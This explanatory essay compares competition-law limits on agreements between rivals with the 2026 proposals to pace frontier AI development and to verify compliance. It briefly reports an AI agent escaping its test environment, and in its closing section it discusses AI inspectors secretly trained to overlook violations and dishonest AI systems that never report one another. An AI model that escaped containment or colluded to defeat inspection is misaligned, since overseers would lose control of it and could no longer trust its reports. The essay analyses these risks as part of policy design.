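Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors once agreed that by 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met a higher welfare standard, the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would grow more slowly and have slightly more room. Inspectors could have checked the farms, and the supermarkets sold most of the country's chicken, so few shoppers could have bought cheaper chicken elsewhere.

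The agreement failed because competition law forbade it. In January 2015 the Dutch competition authority concluded that the agreement would take the cheapest chicken off the shelves without giving shoppers enough in return. The authority surveyed shoppers and found that they would pay about 82 cents a kilogram for improvements that would cost €1.46 a kilogram.

That calculation valued the chickens' welfare only at what shoppers would pay for it, and it treated people only as customers. Someone who buys the cheap chicken when others do may still vote for a law banning it. Similarly, some of the Staffordshire potters who worked children long hours petitioned for a law against it.

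Dutch supermarkets did not need the agreement to improve chicken welfare. Campaigners kept shaming individual chains, the chains raised their own standards, and in 2020 the Dutch competition authority reported that the chicken on sale exceeded the standard it had rejected. The campaigns were helped by welfare labels that are easy to see and supermarket chains that are easy to name. However, Dutch farms export much of their chicken, and the supermarkets' standards don't cover those birds.

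The European Commission relaxed its approach in its June 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors. Firms may now agree on a sustainability standard with little legal risk if they meet several conditions. Any competitor must be free to join, nobody outside may be forced to comply, and members must be free to exceed the standard. Members may share only the sensitive business information that the standard requires. Finally, either the members must together hold no more than 20% of the market, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce choice.

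The last condition makes it harder to protect a costly commitment. A group with 20% of the market leaves 80% to outsiders who can undercut it, and a group large enough to prevent that is not allowed to raise prices much. An agreement that fails these conditions can still be lawful if, among other things, its benefits to customers make up for the harm. The firms have to judge that for themselves, and the Commission can fine them if it disagrees. But the Commission placed agreements that only make firms obey a binding international treaty, such as one banning child labour, outside the prohibition altogether. Two European shoe companies could therefore agree not to buy from suppliers who break such a treaty.

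American courts have been less receptive. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Somebody worried about competitive selection would want to make that same argument, but under the ruling competitors have to take it to Congress.

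### Four executives in nine hours

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports 1,134 signers. Employees can't commit their employers, so the letter bound nobody. But it dealt with the right problem, because no rule on the speed of AI research can work until somebody can measure that speed.

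In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the response that day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI laboratory, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by lunchtime. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and added that the details needed working out.

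Anthropic committed, without waiting for the others, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. But none of the four executives said how much their company would slow down, so the evaluators had no promised pace to check. Such endorsements can still matter if the contest is a Stag Hunt, but they matter little in a Prisoners' Dilemma.

The companies' conduct suggests that short pauses are closer to the Stag Hunt. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Neither waited for other companies to do the same, although Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both acknowledge that pausing puts them at a competitive disadvantage. No company has yet volunteered for a pause long enough to lose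 its lead.

Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Customers who pay for better models lose something if all the suppliers slow down together, just as Dutch shoppers would have lost the cheapest chicken.

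The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and similar opinions on the same day are not enough by themselves. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. A private deal to delay training would carry much more legal risk, given the engineers' case. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

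Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify for companies which conversations are safe, but it would not let them punish a member that broke a promise. It would therefore help them share safety research more than it would help them keep to a slowdown.

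### A law with power to stop training

Amodei calls his November essay an early outline of possible legislation based on five principles. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes the principles.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever a company starts training or internally using a frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents |
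| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors have |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model may help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching gains in safety and security |

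This is the only plan from 2026 discussed here that deals fully with inspection and penalties. An evaluator who works inside the company can see what its staff are training, which an annual report may not reveal. Blocking a model also costs the company more than a typical fine. California's 2025 frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a company that has just raised $81 billion could easily afford.

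Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. A court can award damages only after the harm, and only from a company that still exists and can pay. Both also want states to be free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones.

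Until Congress acts, the only such speed limit is the one Anthropic has set for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter voluntary wait to pressure to keep pace with competitors.

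Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise almost worthless. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and accused Amodei of proposing to slow down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that, once AI starts improving itself, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the capability he worries about. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the waits Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

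### Measuring intelligence by guessing words

OpenAI prefers a limit on capability to a limit on speed. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

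Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a basis for industry-wide limits the week before, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

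(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a language model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He finds perplexity useful for research and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, and companies can easily game it. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, because perplexity is measured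 before that stage begins.

Two models with a perplexity of 4 could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A company that reached the perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to stop improving its model's predictions and spend the computing power on reinforcement learning instead. This would resemble the fixed-price markets in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, where sellers who can't compete on price compete by relaxing their moral standards. Limits on several measures would be harder to get around, and Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements.

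OpenAI's proposal is much vaguer about enforcement than Amodei's. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores also has a drawback, because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. This was a small race to the top, in a practice that was easy for a rival to match.

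### Promises with and without inspectors

The American government's own effort is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signers called it "morally binding".

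The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know those standards.

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. New York drivers chose lenient garages for their emissions tests, and the garages that failed cars lost customers. Under Amodei's plan, the government would do the testing itself or license the testers, which would reduce that danger as long as companies could not choose among them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

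Even an inspector a company welcomes may not be able to tell the public much. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

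This is a reasonable motive, but it lets competition interfere with a check on competition. Rivals have to rely on METR's account of what it saw. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams, and a conclusion is harder to dismiss when several evaluators reach it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for them to monitor: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides up its computing power.

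International promises are looser still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings of serious incidents.

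The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to go further. In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports an American claim that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this claim.

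| Attempt | Who has promised or would have to comply | What anybody checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| Executives' endorsements, September | Nobody, except Anthropic on admitting evaluators | Anthropic's safety practices, through embedded evaluators | Embarrassment |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | Controls, through auditors they hire | No legal penalty |
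| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Models, "where appropriate" | None stated |
| US-China talks, September and November | Two governments, loosely | Incidents that either side reports | None stated |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Anthropic | Possibly its use of new models, through embedded evaluators | Embarrassment |
| OpenAI's capability limits, proposed | Frontier developers that agree | Perplexity and safeguards | Not stated |
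| Amodei's legislation, proposed | American companies at or near the frontier | Training, models and safety practices | A ban on training or release |

Most of these agreements resemble the early ILO's conventions more than the Factory Acts, because they rely mainly on reputation rather than legal enforcement. A signer that breaks its word loses some reputation, which may be enough to protect commitments that are easy to keep, such as reporting incidents. It is unlikely to be enough when a company believes that a few months' lead is worth tens of billions of dollars.

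### Who gains from a slowdown

David Sacks, a former Trump official and technology investor, suspects the companies want rules because rules would protect them from competitors. On the evening of the September endorsements, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to turn regulation to their own advantage.

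Anthropic partly met the challenge eleven weeks later with its delay and 14-day wait. An owner who wanted only to burden others would have no reason to go first. Amodei's law would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, sparing the small firms that regulation usually hurts most.

Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable about capability thresholds, which may favor the leader. A company just below a threshold needs expensive safeguards before it can catch up, while the leader probably meets the standard already if it helped to write it. A waiting period hurts the leader most, because it has the best model to hold back. Whether a law amounts to capture therefore depends on details such as who sets the thresholds, and the proposals leave most of those open.

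Sacks and others also object that a slowdown would help China. Amodei accepts that this limits how much democracies can slow down. In the September essay, which Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead.

According to Parekh, Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If every wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese companies never paused, a six-month lead would last for two or three waits of 60 to 90 days, and a twelve-month lead for four to six. If each wait were 14 days, a six-month lead would last for about thirteen waits. The longer the waits, the sooner the United States would need an agreement with China or some way of slowing China down.

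Amodei proposes tightening controls on exports of advanced chips while seeking an agreement. Mowshowitz also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Like the Royal Navy's actions against foreign slavers, chip controls hold back an outsider without its consent. They may also make the Chinese government less willing to sign an agreement. Britain got treaties more easily from states that needed its goodwill than from those that saw searches of their ships as an insult.

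### Rivals who will not agree

Carlsmith is optimistic about agreements on rules that would leave everybody better off. Nobody in an arms race wants to waste money on weapons that only cancel out the other side's, so the difficulty is making promises that others can believe. He hopes better technology will help with that.

An actor that wants only to expand has no such interest in a deal. Carlsmith compares cooperating with an actor like this to cooperating with a leopard. In a Prisoners' Dilemma it can make sense to be the first to keep the rule and hope the other side reciprocates, but a rival that values the race itself won't.

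Paying such a rival to stop doesn't work either. A factory owner who has no objection to child labour might accept money to give it up, and spend the money on a house. But an actor that wants only to grow will accept a payment only if the payment helps it grow at least as much as the rule holds it back. The deal would leave that actor no weaker than before and make those who paid it poorer.

The others would therefore have to impose the rule while they were still strong enough. If AI speeds up growth from one round a year to ten, as in the earlier comparison, they might have years to act instead of decades.

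Carlsmith finds the remedy frightening too. It could mean banning the creation of minds with such values, or enforcing limits on population, economic growth, technology, armies and space settlement. It reminds him of the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warns that people who support strong control usually imagine their favourite version of it and may get a totalitarian one. They might also get the faults of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and stop learning.

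He also doubts whether such control is possible. The people in charge would have to foresee threats, avoid splitting into factions, and keep their values from drifting while still allowing some change. Selection would also continue among the enforcers. If officials who enjoy power are better at getting promoted, an institution founded to restrain ruthless actors could end up in the hands of a few. Altman and Brockman favor keeping some rivalry for a related reason, crediting competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

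At Carlsmith's talk, a listener suggested banning only the actors whose main goal is to expand and leaving everybody else free. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would be easier to live with, but thought one would still have to consider all the other advantages ruthless actors might have, such as a willingness to lie, steal or cause suffering.

None of the 2026 proposals comes near the degree of control that worries Carlsmith. A 90-day wait doesn't stop anyone from developing AI, and Congress can repeal any law it passes. The danger would grow if the limits became permanent, global and enforced by a single body. But a rule without those features lets a rival stay outside it by refusing to agree. Carlsmith does not claim to know where between these the right limit lies, and he wants people to look closely at the downsides of restraint.

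### Could AI make promises easier to check?

Much of the difficulty in checking whether companies keep their commitments comes from secrets. METR's researchers saw evidence that they could not publish because competitors would have used it. An AI inspector might avoid this problem. Two companies could jointly choose a model, let it read both companies' training records on a sealed computer, and allow it to send out only one word, "kept" or "broken". They could then delete that copy of the model so that it retained nothing it had read, which is impossible with a human inspector.

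AI could also make checking faster and cheaper. A company's staff produce far more code and messages than a few evaluators can read, but a model could go through them every day. In the table at the start of this section, if the rival takes twelve rounds to catch cheating, a party is better off honest only when the chance of another round is at least 94%. That threshold falls to 50% if the rival catches it after one round. Daily checks might therefore sustain agreements that would have collapsed with yearly inspections.

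Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though. A company that trained the AI inspector could have taught it to overlook certain things, and developers don't yet have reliable ways to find such hidden habits. Mohseni's model also shows that if dishonest AI systems never report one another, a company whose research agents and inspectors are copies of the same AI may have no effective inspection.

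Governments that don't trust each other's software could check hardware instead. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the owner's declared training records. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so inspectors would probably sample at least one chip used in a secret run.

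If a country has 100,000 such chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. The method needs a fairly complete list of who owns which chips, and chips that the owner can't tamper with. It also gets weaker as companies learn to train equally good models with less computing power. If the forbidden run needed only 100 chips, the same 300 inspections would find it about a quarter of the time, and inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks such gains in training efficiency are a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.
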